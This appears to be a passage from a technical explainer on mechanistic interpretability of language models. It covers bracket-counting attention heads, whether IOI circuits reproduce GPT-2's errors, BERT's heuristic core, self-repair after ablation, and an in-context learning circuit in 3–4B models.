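| GPT-2 Large | 88% | 0% | 18 | 4 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0% | 0% | 38 | 4 |
| Llama2-7b | 100% | 1% | 18 | 2 |
| CodeLlama-7b | 98% | 87% | 27 | 7 |
| Pythia-6.9b | 100% | 83% | 23 | 4 |

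Most of the accurate heads worked for only one number of brackets. A head could do this without counting. For example, one that always favours "))))" would score 100% on prompts that need four brackets and 0% on the rest. These heads may therefore favour the same output whatever the prompt, like the heads in Chinchilla that always attend to the same option letter.

In CodeLlama-7b, a Meta model for writing code, only one of the 1,024 heads was accurate for all four numbers. That head, head 0 in layer 30, was right nearly 100% of the time, while the full model averaged 96%. The comparison favours the head because it only has to rank the right token above three others, whereas the model chooses from its whole vocabulary.

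The head attends mainly to the first function name whose bracket is still open. In these prompts that should be "print", which comes before every "str(". Information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so whatever the head copies from "print" can't depend on how many brackets follow. The number of brackets must affect the head's output in another way, for example by changing how the head divides its attention between "print" and other tokens.

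Rai and colleagues also checked how selective each component is, meaning whether it raises a bracket token only when that token is the right one. They counted a token as raised if the component's logit for it was at least half the component's highest logit. A few heads and MLP neurons usually raised the right token, but none was highly selective, because they also raised wrong ones. For instance, one neuron in CodeLlama raises ")))" whenever it raises "))))".

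### How unreliable heads outweigh a reliable one

Because the heads' contributions to each logit add up, a model can answer wrongly even when one of its heads gets the answer right. In an invented example, a prompt needs four brackets. A reliable head adds 3 to the logit of "))))" and 1 to that of ")))", and three unreliable heads each add 1 to ")))" whatever the prompt. The totals are 3 for "))))" and 4 for ")))", so the model outputs one bracket too few.

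| Contribution | Logit of ")))" | Logit of "))))" |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable head | 1 | 3 |
| Three unreliable heads | 3 | 0 |
| Total | 4 | 3 |
| Total with the reliable head's output doubled | 5 | 6 |

The model wrongly answers ")))", and doubling the reliable head's output corrects it. On a prompt that needs three brackets, the reliable head would add 3 to ")))" and 1 to "))))". With the unreliable heads included, the totals would be 6 and 1, so the model would answer correctly and the unreliable heads would look helpful. Llama2-7b's results fit this pattern, with 100% accuracy on prompts that need three brackets and 1% on prompts that need four.

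Rai and colleagues tried the same correction on real models. They ranked the heads first by how many bracket counts each head was accurate for, then by a score that combines how often the head raises the right token with how selective it is. They multiplied the top heads' outputs by a factor between 1.1 and 2, chosen separately for each model. In GPT-2 XL, strengthening ten heads raised accuracy from 0% to about 100% at both three and four brackets. With 60 heads strengthened, every model reached about 100% at every bracket count, except GPT-2 Small at four.

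The change did little harm to other coding. On HumanEval, a benchmark of programming problems, strengthening 20 heads lowered CodeLlama's score from 30.5% to 29.9% and raised Llama2-7b's from 11.6% to 17.1%.

The method helped less with arithmetic. Pythia-6.9b's accuracy on multiplication rose from 14% to 35%, but the newer Llama3-8b gained at most 6 percentage points on any operation, and GPT-2 XL stayed at 0% on addition. Strengthening a head can help only if the head already favours the right answer, and GPT-2 XL may have no such heads for addition.

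### What the improvement says about the cause

The bracket results are good evidence that the models had information about the right answer but failed to use it. The researchers strengthened the same heads on every prompt, and accuracy at one and two brackets stayed almost perfect, so the gains don't come simply from strengthening heads that always favour "))))".

These results are weaker evidence that the unreliable heads caused the errors. Strengthening a reliable head would also work if that head were too weak to outweigh a general preference for short runs of brackets, whatever caused that preference. A more direct test would weaken the unreliable heads, leave the reliable ones unchanged and check whether the errors disappear.

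A strengthened head also changes the input to later layers, so some of the gain may come through other components. In GPT-2 Medium, strengthening ten reliable heads gave about 100% accuracy at four brackets. Strengthening five heads that work at earlier positions in the prompt as well reduced accuracy to 4%, even though activation patching had identified them as important for the task. Simple addition can't explain that drop, because those five heads don't write to the position where the model makes its prediction.

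Another puzzle is why the method failed on GPT-2 Small. Like GPT-2 Medium, this model has one head that is accurate at four brackets, and its top heads are about as selective as Medium's. Rai and colleagues could not explain the failure. They also warn that their artificial prompts may exaggerate the method's success. All the prompts nest "str(" inside "print(", so "sound" here means only that a mechanism works at four depths of a single pattern.

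### Does a circuit make the same mistakes as the model?

If other components push a model towards wrong answers, a circuit that leaves them out should do better than the model. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, tested this by dividing prompts into those the model gets right and those it gets wrong, and measuring agreement on each group:

correct agreement = share of the model's right answers that the circuit also gives

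error agreement = share of the model's wrong answers that the circuit also gives

When only the two names in the prompt were compared, GPT-2 small preferred the wrong one on 884 of 100,000 IOI prompts. Because errors are so rare, a circuit that always chose the right name would match the model on 99.1% of all prompts but have an error agreement of 0%. Faithfulness also hides this mismatch because it averages the logit difference over all prompts.

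The researchers tested the circuit that Wang and colleagues found by hand and three that automated methods found. ACDC goes through the connections one at a time and removes those that barely affect the output, EAP-IG estimates each connection's importance from gradients, and Edge Pruning learns which connections to keep. All three methods select circuits for matching the model's full output, including its errors, rather than for giving the right answer. The table shows the results with mean ablation. The last column includes only right answers that the model chose by about as small a margin as its wrong ones.

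| Circuit | Faithfulness | Error agreement | Correct agreement | Correct agreement, similar margins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By hand, 26 heads | 0.96 | 15.2% | 99.5% | 94.9% |
| ACDC, 402 connections | 1.17 | 11.8% | 97.3% | 91.1% |
| EAP-IG, 6,498 connections | 0.99 | 41.7% | 99.1% | 81.9% |
| Edge Pruning, about 260 connections | 1.49 | 11.4% | 98.3% | 93.0% |

There are only two names to choose from, so a circuit that doesn't repeat the model's error gives the right answer. The circuit found by hand does this for about 85% of the model's mistakes. Nainani and colleagues found the same tendency on prompts that mention both names twice, where ablation cuts the connections that would push the circuit toward the wrong name.

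### Narrow margins and rare errors

Some of this gap could arise simply because the model's errors usually have smaller margins than its right answers. If the wrong name's logit is only 0.2 higher than the right name's, any small change can reverse the answer. Zhang and colleagues therefore matched errors with right answers by margin, and were able to pair 805 of the 884 errors with a right answer whose margin was within 0.1 logits of the error's.

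The EAP-IG circuit's agreement with the model's right answers fell to 81.9% on these pairs, so narrow margins explain part of its gap between right answers and errors. The circuit found by hand still agreed with 94.9% of the right answers and only 14.8% of the errors. Ablation moves this circuit towards the right name rather than simply adding noise, which would reverse right and wrong answers about equally often at the same margin.

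The control made more difference on multiple-choice science questions. For Llama-3.1 8B on the harder set, a circuit with 2% of the connections agreed with 80.0% of all right answers but only 46.7% of those with narrow margins, which was lower than the 54.9% of errors it agreed with. On the easier set, circuits of several sizes for Gemma-2 2B kept gaps of 15 to 21 points.

Errors might also be too rare for the search methods to learn from. Of the 13,000 IOI prompts used to find circuits, the model got only 135 wrong. Giving errors half of the total weight in an ACDC search raised average error agreement from 9.3% to 37.0%, but lowered correct agreement from 98.7% to 91.0%. Using 500 errors and 500 right answers gave 44.2% error agreement and 91.4% correct agreement.

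The rarity of errors only partly explains why a circuit matches a model's wrong answers less often than its right ones, since the gap can remain even when errors are common. Gemma-2 2B answered 38% of the harder science questions in the search set wrongly. A circuit with 1% of its connections agreed with 80.3% of the model's right answers but 54.4% of its wrong ones.

The main exception is a task about Python docstrings, the text inside a function that describes its arguments. A small transformer with four layers and no MLPs must choose the next argument from 14 names, and it fails on 35% of prompts. With mean ablation, the EAP-IG circuit's answer matched the model's on 69.4% of the errors and 65.6% of the right answers. The match was higher on errors partly because the circuit lost so many right answers. Replacing the ablated components with constants tuned to match the model's output raised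 the match on right answers to about 90% and lowered it on errors to about 60%.

### Restoring what the IOI circuit leaves out

Zhang and colleagues then added parts back to the circuit found by hand so that it reproduced more of the model's errors. Each addition was a node, meaning one head's output at one kind of position, such as that of the object being given. The search rewarded agreement with the model on its errors, and penalised size and any large loss of agreement on its correct answers. It selected 63 of 3,574 possible additions.

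The model made 225 errors on 26,000 new prompts. The smaller circuit reproduced 14.2% of these errors, and the larger circuit reproduced 75.1%, an increase of 137 errors. The share of the model's correct answers that the circuit reproduced fell from 99.3% to 98.9%, a loss of 106 answers. On another 5,200 prompts, that share fell slightly more, by 0.85 percentage points.

By comparison, random additions of the same structure reached an error agreement of 17% to 41%, with a median of 29%. Restoring almost anything seems to bring the circuit closer to the model, but the selected nodes did much better. Adding a constant to the logit of the wrong name reached only 20.4% for the same loss of right answers. The published circuit therefore lacks both a general push towards the wrong name and information about which prompts the model will get wrong.

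### How "Sara" becomes "Courtney"

One of the recovered errors is on the prompt "Then, Sara and Courtney went to the hospital. Courtney gave a bone to". The right answer is "Sara", which the published circuit chooses, but GPT-2 small and the extended circuit prefer "Courtney". The researchers trace the error through heads that are already in the published circuit:

1. Restored heads read information from the object, "bone".
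2. This changes how the S-inhibition heads, which normally steer attention away from the giver, read the second "Courtney".
3. Their altered output changes the queries of the name movers, which now attend more to "Courtney".
4. The name movers copy "Courtney" to the output.

To test the later steps, Zhang and colleagues inserted the change in the S-inhibition heads' output into the name movers' queries in the published circuit and left everything else the same. The circuit then chose the wrong name on 120 of the 137 prompts with newly recovered errors.

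The researchers tested the object's role by replacing what the restored heads read from it with what they would have read from "snack". The model then gave the right answer on 107 of the 137 prompts. When they repeated the swap but held the S-inhibition heads' outputs fixed, 68 of those 107 corrections disappeared. Much, but not all, of the object's influence therefore passes through the S-inhibition heads.

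Errors can also start at the correct name, where five first-layer heads change the stored information. This alters the keys that later heads use to find the name. The name movers then retrieve it less, and the negative name movers, which suppress it, retrieve it more. Inserting only these altered keys reproduced 35 of the 137 errors. The other change alone reproduced 120, so at least 18 errors occurred with either change alone.

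### Are the restored parts heuristics?

The restored parts look like missing pieces of the published circuit's computation. They affect the answer mainly by changing the inputs to heads in that circuit, rather than by adding a name to the output themselves, as a second set of heads would. Two of the five first-layer heads, 0.1 and 0.10, are already in the published circuit as duplicate-token heads at the second mention of the giver. The extension restores what they write at the recipient's name.

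The object's influence is harder to classify. Who receives the object shouldn't depend on whether it is a bone or a snack. GPT-2 may have learned that certain objects go with certain names or kinds of sentence, which would be a heuristic if it often led to the right answer. The influence could also be interference, in which information useful for predicting other text disrupts this task. Zhang and colleagues could not identify which property of the object matters.

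How the 63 nodes were chosen doesn't tell us whether the object's influence is a heuristic, because the search rewarded adding nodes that reproduced the model's errors. To show that it is a heuristic, one would have to test the object's influence on ordinary prompts and find that it favours the right name more often than not.

Some evidence suggests that the nodes help on prompts the model gets right. With resample ablation, adding them raised correct agreement from 91.4% to 97.7%. But the increase may have occurred only because the nodes replaced misleading outputs from another prompt, not because they contributed anything useful themselves.

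Components outside a circuit may follow the same rule as the circuit. *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores* reports that models trained on modular addition, where numbers wrap around like hours on a clock, can spread one computation over many equivalent parts. If the same happens in IOI, a circuit could omit many active components without omitting a rule.

### When the object is "the keys"

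*Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* found an even larger effect of the object on IOI errors. It tested GPT-2 small on 300 prompts covering eight objects. The model failed 42 of the 45 prompts in which someone gives "the keys" (93.3%), but only 7.5% of the others. Across five randomly generated sets of prompts, the failure rate for "the keys" stayed between 75% and 93%.

In a sparse autoencoder, the feature most closely associated with failure was labeled "cryptographic keys" and was 56 times as strong on failed prompts as on successful ones. One possible explanation is that GPT-2 confused door keys with encryption keys and lost track of the names.

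The controls did not support the idea that this feature causes the failures. Accuracy on the "keys" prompts stayed about the same when the feature was removed from the model's activity (6.7% before, 4.4% after). A simple classifier predicted failures as well from the model's raw activity as from the 100 features most associated with failure. In four of the five sets of prompts, a different feature had the strongest association with failure. The feature may only indicate that the prompt contains the word "keys". The failures could also come from several features or an earlier layer, which the removal test would miss.

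Some mistakes may also come from a heuristic based on a common phrase, without GPT-2 confusing the two people. The study counted an answer as right only if the first word the model wrote was the recipient's name. After "gave the keys to", GPT-2 might well write "the", as in "the keys to the house". This heuristic would compete with the rule for supplying a name, but Zhang and colleagues' tests would not detect it because they compare only the two names. Checking which words GPT-2 wrote on the failed prompts would show whether this happened.

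### When a general rule is built on heuristics

Heuristics can cause errors and still be necessary for correct answers. For example, all of BERT's subnetworks share nine attention heads, even the subnetworks that fail on trick sentence pairs. Bhaskar and colleagues call these heads the heuristic core. They examined how BERT changed during training to understand how heuristics and the general solution came to share these heads.

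One possibility was that separate subnetworks competed and the general one eventually determined the model's answers. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes this happening in a small model trained on modular addition. The model first memorised the sums in its training data, then learned a general method, which represents each number as an angle on a circle and adds the angles. Its answers to new sums became almost perfect only later, as a penalty on large weights removed the memorised answers. For a while, the model had a general method but did not use it reliably, much as in the bracket task.

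Bhaskar and colleagues found evidence that BERT doesn't learn in the same way. If it did, subnetworks that follow different rules should have few parts in common, and the smallest subnetwork that matches the full model on trick pairs should shrink as the general rule takes over. They found neither pattern. They made 12 subnetworks by removing half of BERT's components. All 12 stayed within 3 percentage points of the full model on ordinary data, but they differed greatly on sentences such as "If the artist slept, the actor ran", which doesn't imply "The actor ran".

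| Subnetwork | Accuracy on "if" sentences | Accuracy on pairs with the two people swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Number 5 | 50.2% | 19.5% |
| Number 8 | 18.0% | 41.4% |

The nine heads that all 12 subnetworks shared were also in the subnetworks found just before BERT began to generalise. As BERT learned to handle trick pairs, a larger subnetwork was needed to match its performance on them. Bhaskar and colleagues conclude that BERT first learned heads that compute shallow features, such as which words occur in both sentences, and then added heads that compute more from those features.

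Ablation supports this account. Removing one of the nine heads, head 0 in layer 4, reduced accuracy on the swapped pairs from 86.7% to 45.4% but barely changed accuracy on ordinary data. With two others also removed, accuracy was 3.6% on the swapped pairs and 80.4% on ordinary data. Removing these heads to stop BERT from using word overlap would therefore make it rely on that shortcut even more. But not all nine are necessary for the general solution. Removing head 10 in layer 10 raised accuracy on the "if" sentences from 33.0% to 41.1%.

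*Bigram Subnetworks* (Chang and Bergen, 2025) provides related evidence from newer models. In language models with up to 1 billion parameters, it found subnetworks that predict the next token from the current token alone. Some contained less than 0.2% of the parameters, yet they were critical to the full model's performance.

Bhaskar and colleagues found similar results in RoBERTa and GPT-2, but they caution that models with 7 billion parameters or more may learn differently. The bracket results give some reason for that caution, because strengthening reliable heads was enough to correct the larger models. This suggests that the outputs of reliable and unreliable heads can be partly separated.

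### Can a model that uses heuristics have the sound rule?

Beckmann and Queloz say a model has "principled understanding" when it has a compact circuit for the principle that connects many facts, as in modular addition. They expect such circuits to exist alongside simpler mechanisms, so they think it is more useful to ask which mechanism handles a given task than whether language models in general understand anything.

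One example is Othello-GPT, which researchers trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without showing it the board or the rules. It developed an internal record of which player held each square. When researchers altered this record, the model chose moves that were legal on the altered board, so it was evidently using the record. But it seemed to rely on the record less near the end of a game. The researchers who observed this suggest that the model uses simpler heuristics instead when few squares are left.

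On this view, Othello-GPT can track the board even if it doesn't always do so. But a model is harder to trust when heuristics run beside a circuit, because we can't tell from a right answer which mechanism produced it. The modular addition model is also unusual in that training removed most of what it had memorised, whereas the language models in the bracket study kept their unreliable heads.

*The Heuristics Hypothesis*, a LessWrong post, argues instead that a network is only a bag of heuristics. It holds that we can understand a network through a set of heuristics that is faithful, complete, minimal and comprehensible, without finding the network's "true features". On this account, there may be no separate sound rule that the heuristics obscure. A rule that looks general would be one heuristic that applies widely, or several that each handle cases the others miss.

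The two sides could agree on every measurement in the bracket study and still disagree about whether GPT-2 XL has a rule. Four of its heads favour the right token for at least two different numbers of brackets, and strengthening ten heads is enough to make the model succeed. The model plausibly has a rule if that means containing a mechanism that can apply it, but not if the rule must normally determine the answer, because the model is always wrong at three and four brackets. Beckmann and Queloz hold that an internal state represents something only if it helps cause the model's successful behaviour. GPT-2 XL's heads might meet that standard at one or two brackets, but they don't at three or four until someone strengthens them.

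In BERT, by contrast, the heads behind the shortcut also supply the general solution. Using heuristics is then part of how the model applies the rule, so it can't count against the model having one. How far the combined solution extends matters more, and BERT's 33% on the "if" sentences suggests that it doesn't extend very far.

The disagreement is easier to test on CodeLlama's best head. This head was nearly perfect on prompts with one to four brackets, but those prompts all used the same two functions. If it also works with other functions, square brackets and deeper nesting, its rule would be hard to call a heuristic. If it fails, its rule would be another heuristic that happened to cover every prompt in the test.

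## Why can removing a component misstate what it did?

Removing a component can misstate what it did because the rest of the model may respond to its absence. Other components may supply the same answer or stop suppressing it, so the measured damage is smaller than the component's own contribution. Researchers call this self-repair. It complicates the search for heuristics because a behaviour that survives the removal looks like evidence of a second rule even when there isn't one.

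### Two routes to one answer

In a made-up example, a model has two routes to the right answer, A and B, and the logit difference is 3 as long as at least one works.

| Removed | Logit difference |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 |
| A | 3 |
| B | 3 |
| A and B | 0 |

The two routes together account for the whole effect, but a researcher who removed one at a time would conclude that neither matters. If each route always added 1.5, removing one would leave 1.5, and the two separate losses would sum to the joint loss. Here the separate losses sum to zero, so the effect of at least one route must depend on whether the other is present.

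Faithfulness doesn't reveal the problem. A circuit that contains only A still reaches 3 when everything else is ablated, which is a perfect score. Wang and colleagues therefore added a test of completeness, which removes the same set of components, K, from the circuit and from the full model and compares what is left:

incompleteness = |score of the circuit without K − score of the full model without K|

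If K is route A, removing it drops the circuit that contains only A to 0, while the full model stays at 3. Adding B to the circuit closes this gap. A complete circuit should pass this test for every K, but a circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, so researchers can try only some. Wang and colleagues report that their IOI circuit did much better than a simpler circuit that was also faithful, but still failed the hardest tests.

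An ablation can also understate a component's contribution even when no other component takes over its job. Suppose component A adds 4 to the logit difference, another component subtracts half of whatever A adds, and the rest of the model adds 1. The total is 4 − 2 + 1 = 3. Without A, the opposing component has nothing to subtract, and the total is 1. Removing A therefore lowers the logit difference by 2, half of what A contributed.

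### From backup heads to self-repair

In 2022, Wang and colleagues removed GPT-2 small's three name movers and found that the backup name movers took over, an example of self-repair. They called this their most surprising case of redundancy and warned that ablating part of a model changes the structure researchers find in it.

A year later, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) reported something similar for whole layers in *The Hydra Effect*. When they ablated one attention layer on prompts about facts, another layer compensated. They also found that late MLP layers lower the logit of whichever token the model currently ranks highest. These layers could produce compensation like that in the last example, because they suppress the token less when an earlier layer stops promoting it.

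McGrath and colleagues found this compensation even in models trained without dropout, a technique that switches off random parts of a network during training and so might lead it to develop backup components. They also found that ablating a layer affected only a small number of later layers, so the compensation was fairly local.

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) looked for self-repair in several model families and across ordinary training text, rather than on one task. They found that it was noisy, usually restoring only part of the lost effect but sometimes more than making up for it. They doubted that it had a single cause, and identified two contributors.

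Removing a component can misstate what it did because the removal also changes the effects of other components. This happens partly through LayerNorm, which rescales the residual stream to a standard size before the model uses it. If a component contributes 2 to a stream of size 10, its contribution becomes 0.2 after rescaling. If removing another component shrinks the stream to 8, the same contribution becomes 0.25. It also happens through a small number of late MLP neurons that counteract an earlier head, and do so less when a researcher removes that head.

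### Removing the main heads first

A backup that did nothing until the main heads were gone would be impossible to find in the intact model. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, prove this by constructing a case in which such a backup and an irrelevant component have the same activity, the same gradient and the same ablation effect. Their solution is to ablate every candidate head twice, once with the main heads in place and once without them:

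score = effect of removing the head when the main heads are gone − effect of removing it when they are present

The method measures the effect as the change in all the model's output logits, weighting likely tokens more heavily. It therefore works without the right answer or a list of backup heads, although a researcher still has to specify the main heads.

On IOI, with the three name movers as the main heads, the score ranked a documented backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The best method using only the intact model reached 67%, and the best using only the damaged model reached 77%. Gong and colleagues then replaced the name movers with other sets of three heads at a similar depth whose removal did similar damage. The figure fell to 40%, so the ranking depends on which heads are missing, not just on how much damage their removal does. Holding LayerNorm's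 scaling fixed raised the original 94% to 98%, which rules out rescaling as the reason the backups stand out.

Removing the name movers lowered the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight documented backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times the damage expected from their separate effects.

To check that the backups' response had preserved the answer, Gong and colleagues removed the name movers again but held the backups at their outputs from the intact model, much as the Aunt Sally experiment froze the attention of other heads. Performance fell by a further 0.57. Freezing the eight heads that the new score ranked highest lowered it by 0.90. Freezing eight random heads lowered it by 0.27, though this figure varied widely from run to run.

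They also tested whether these heads make the circuit more complete. They removed the name movers from each circuit and from the full model, and compared how far the logit difference fell.

| Circuit | Incompleteness |
|---|---|
| IOI circuit without backups | 0.47 |
| The same plus eight random heads | 0.50 |
| Published circuit, including its backups | 0.30 |
| Circuit without backups plus the top eight heads by the new score | 0.24 |
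| Circuit without backups plus the eight heads with the largest effects once the name movers are gone | 0.18 |

The new score halves the gap, but a cruder selection that finds backups poorly leaves the smallest gap. Removing heads chosen only for their large effects in the damaged model also changed the output on unrelated text more than three times as much. A circuit can therefore score well by including heads that matter for many things. The test also uses only one choice of K, the name movers. If the full model's loss here was close to the 0.28 measured earlier, the remaining gap of 0.24 is nearly as large as the response the circuit is supposed to reproduce.

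The evidence outside IOI is weaker. The score agreed with a separate measure of repair in 11 of 12 tests covering four groups of heads, but the average correlation across the tests was only 0.12. In eight other models, adding the top-scoring heads to an induction circuit always beat adding random heads, but it beat adding the model's next-strongest induction heads in only five.

### Was the compensation there all along?

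Gong and colleagues call the backups dormant, but the backups contributed 0.57 before any removal, which suggests that they were already partly active. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) go further and argue that nothing switches on. They argue that the components that appear to compensate respond to the main ones all the time, and that an ablation only makes this response visible.

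A component that switches on when the signal disappears can give the same before-and-after measurements as one that responds in proportion to the signal. Ahmad and colleagues therefore varied the signal gradually.

They used four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and asked each whether a statement was true or false. Every true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact it asserted. In each model, one or two MLP neurons, which they call the core, carried 53–57% of the effect on the verdict. They then set each core neuron to chosen values between, and beyond, the values it has on the two statements, and described each setting as a dose:

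dose = (value given to the neuron − midpoint) / (half the difference between its own value and its partner value)

Suppose a neuron has the value 6 on a true statement and 2 on the false one, so the midpoint is 4 and half the difference is 2. On the true statement, the doses are:

| Value given to the neuron | Dose |
|---|---|
| 6, its normal value | +1 |
| 4, the midpoint | 0 |
| 2, its value on the false statement | −1 |
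| 0, as in zero ablation | −2 |

Only setting the neuron to the midpoint between its two values removes the information about whether the statement is true. Zero ablation goes well past the midpoint and pushes the neuron further towards "false" than the false statement does. If the neuron's value were 4.5 on the true statement and 3.5 on the false one, zero ablation would be a dose of −8. A researcher who ablates a component over a whole dataset therefore gives a different dose on every prompt, without choosing any of them.

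Mean ablation comes closer to the midpoint on average, but not on every prompt. In the IOI task, replacing a name mover's output with its mean gave a dose outside the range from −1 to +1 on 40% of prompt pairs for name mover 9.6 and 8% for name mover 9.9.

At each dose, Ahmad and colleagues measured how much each later unit contributed to the right verdict. A unit here is a single neuron or a single direction in which a head or MLP writes. They propose that its contribution follows a straight line:

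contribution = own + gamma × dose

"Own" is a unit's contribution at the midpoint, where the core carries no information about the answer. Gamma is how strongly the unit responds to the core. A unit with positive gamma passes on the core's signal and is called a relay. If gamma is negative, the unit is called a counterweight, because it contributes more to the right answer as the core contributes less.

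Of the 81 units tested downstream of the core, 68 (52 counterweights and 16 relays) had a gamma reliably different from zero. The units were chosen because their outputs make words such as "true" and "wrong" more or less likely, so these proportions may not hold for other parts of the models. LayerNorm's rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the responses checked.

A counterweight can oppose or support the right answer. The table shows two counterweights from the Mistral model, with contributions calculated from the fitted lines. The fit is better for the neuron than for the attention direction.

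| Dose | Neuron in layer 31 | Attention direction in layer 22 |
|---|---|---|
| +1 (intact model) | −0.79 | +0.22 |
| 0 | −0.39 | +0.30 |
| −1 | +0.01 | +0.39 |

In the intact model, the neuron pushes against the right verdict and the attention direction supports it. As the core weakens, the neuron's effect shrinks and the attention direction's grows. A before-and-after ablation would make both changes look like compensation.

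### How good is the straight line?

Ahmad and colleagues fitted the lines at doses of +1, 0 and −1, then ran new tests at +½ and −½. The lines typically predicted the new results to within 9% of each unit's range, and accounted for 65–91% of the variation, depending on the model.

This shows that the response is smooth, but not that it is a straight line. The new doses lie between the old ones, and joining neighbouring measurements predicted the results with about a quarter of the squared error of a single straight line. A curve did better still. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge this, and that the line fails beyond −1, where the responses level off.

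Each measurement is a mean over about 480 to 600 pairs of statements, so a smooth rise in the average does not show that a unit responds gradually. The unit could switch on abruptly, but at a different dose for each pair. Plotting the response on individual pairs would show whether this happens.

The models' weights provide some support for a standing response. Units with the largest gammas tended to have input weights that line up best with what the core writes, with a rank correlation of 0.73 across the four models. But this alignment predicted a unit's effect in the intact model about as well as it predicted gamma, so it is not specific evidence about compensation.

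The IOI test is useful because other researchers had already chosen the task and most of the heads. The core was two of the three name movers, 9.6 and 9.9. Ten other heads were in later layers, where the change could reach them. Seven of the ten fitted the line, and all seven were counterweights. None of the heads that the change could not reach had a reliable gamma.

| Head | Role | Gamma |
|---|---|---|
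| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −0.886 |
| 11.2 | Backup name mover | −0.127 |
| 10.2 | Backup name mover | −0.084 |
| 11.6 | Backup name mover, according to Ahmad and colleagues | −0.058 |
| 10.0 | Name mover | −0.055 |
| 11.9 | Backup name mover | −0.018 |
| 10.10 | Backup name mover | −0.018 |

Most of the compensation on this measure comes from head 10.7 rather than the backups. Earlier work showed that 10.7 suppresses whatever token the model is about to predict, so it has less to suppress when the name movers are weaker. The gammas of the five heads labelled as backups total about −0.31, roughly a third of 10.7's. Head 11.6 is not on Wang and colleagues' list of backups, and two heads on it, 10.1 and 10.6, showed no reliable response.

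The remaining exception, negative name mover 11.10, had a curved response. It depended on the core mainly through 10.7. When the researchers controlled 10.7 along with the core, 11.10's response became nearly straight.

These results come from ten heads in one small model, and some are fragile. When Ahmad and colleagues left out the measurement taken on the intact model, two of the seven heads no longer passed the test, and one of the heads that should have been out of reach passed it.

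### What a surviving answer can mean

If compensation is always present, a backup is part of how the model handles ordinary prompts, and a circuit that omits it misdescribes the intact model. A backup that switches on only after damage helps explain the effects of ablation, but not how the model normally answers. Omitting the backup lowers a circuit's score on the completeness test in either case, so the test can't distinguish between the two.

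In IOI, the backups seem to have been partly active before the removal, when they contributed about a third of what they did afterwards. Gong and colleagues also found that the response grew as they removed more of the name movers, which fits a gradual response better than a single switch. However, the one-third figure is based on the total for eight heads, so some could have been silent and others always active.

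A component that opposes the answer differs from a heuristic that solves the task. The Mistral neuron in layer 31 makes the verdict worse in the intact model and contributes almost nothing at a dose of −1. It gives the right verdict real support only when researchers push the core beyond −1, which is further towards the wrong answer than the partner statement would push it. Backup name movers 10.2 and 11.9, by contrast, follow the any-name rule, which can sometimes give the right answer on its own.

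Before treating a correct answer that survives an ablation as evidence of a second rule, a researcher therefore needs to check which components produce it. If a component's direct contribution was negative and becomes less negative after the ablation, the component is only suppressing the answer less. If the contribution is positive and favours the right answer over the wrong one, the component provides a second route to the answer, but it may not implement a second rule, since it could be doing the same thing as the component it replaces.

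### How complete is a circuit for in-context learning?

Language models can learn an invented labelling scheme from examples in the prompt, which is a form of in-context learning. If complaints are followed by "bar" and compliments by "foo", a model will label a new complaint "bar". In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, Gao and Gao (2026) propose a circuit for this behaviour in Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, which have 3 to 4 billion parameters, and claim that it is complete in all three.

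In their account, about twenty heads in Qwen's middle layers store the class of each example sentence at the label that follows it. At the end of the prompt, about ninety "reader" heads find the labels whose stored class matches the new sentence and copy them. The readers become active when an earlier signal indicates that some label has appeared more than once. Another 24 heads, the "brakes", lower the score of the most recent label.

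Removing these heads one at a time would be a poor way to measure what they do. Gao and Gao measure performance by the margin, the log-probability of the right label minus that of the wrong one. Removing any single reader in Qwen lowers the margin by at most 0.09, but removing twenty together lowers it by 0.74. They explain this by the strength of each head's output, which directly adds at most 0.2 to the margin, so a margin of 1.3 requires at least seven heads.

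The brakes counteract the readers' bias toward recent examples, but they look harmful by the same measure because removing all 24 raises the average margin by 1.39. Without them, the model tends to give whichever label came last. The average margin doesn't show this because the last label is often the right one.

Gao and Gao tested whether their circuit is enough by keeping the heads they had named and replacing every other head's output at the last position with that head's output on a similar prompt. They began with 67 heads in Qwen, added 12 after checking heads one by one, and added another 110 when they studied prompts with ordinary words as labels. The table gives Qwen's margins on two kinds of invented label, calculated from the changes they report.

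| Heads left running at the last position | Labels such as "foo" | Labels such as "quil" |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,152 | 0.55 | 1.14 |
| 79 named heads | 0.27 | 0.67 |
| 189 named heads | 1.44 | 2.40 |
| None | −0.14 | 0.19 |

The 79 heads keep roughly half to 60% of the full model's margin, far more than a random set of the same size. The 189 heads produce more than twice the full model's margin. This is a mismatch, as it is for the IOI circuits that outperform GPT-2, and it puts the larger circuit further from the model's behaviour on these prompts than the smaller one.

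Gao and Gao conclude that the circuit is complete in the layers where the mechanism operates, partly because performance did not fall when they removed the unnamed heads from Qwen's upper layers. But performance rose, so those heads were doing something. Gao and Gao describe them as mostly further brakes, heads that oppose the answer in the intact model. A circuit without them will not respond as the model does.

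They also found that the groups of heads they had named had the same effects on new prompts. Both checks differ from the test that Wang and colleagues proposed, which is to remove the same heads from both the circuit and the full model.

The circuits for the other two models contain 122 of SmolLM3's 576 heads (about a fifth) and 163 of Llama's 672 (about a quarter). SmolLM3's circuit also has a larger margin than the full model on both kinds of label. Llama's circuit comes within 0.03 of its full model's margin on labels such as "foo", but exceeds it by 0.75 on labels such as "quil".

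The results depend heavily on what replaces the missing heads. The named heads did no better than random ones when the replacements were average outputs from ordinary text. An early version of the test took replacements from the same prompt with a different pair of invented labels. Those replacements still contained the right pattern, so the 79 heads appeared to beat the full model by 0.49 on labels such as "foo". With a properly matched replacement, they fell 0.28 short of the full model.

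The claim also has a narrow scope. The test replaces heads only at the last position, so it assumes that the rest of the model has already stored the right information at the labels. It covers short sentences, two classes and up to twelve examples. In Qwen, removing the unnamed heads in the first 20 layers still lowers the margin slightly, and Gao and Gao could not find a distinct part responsible for the drop. They don't claim that every head in the circuit is necessary.

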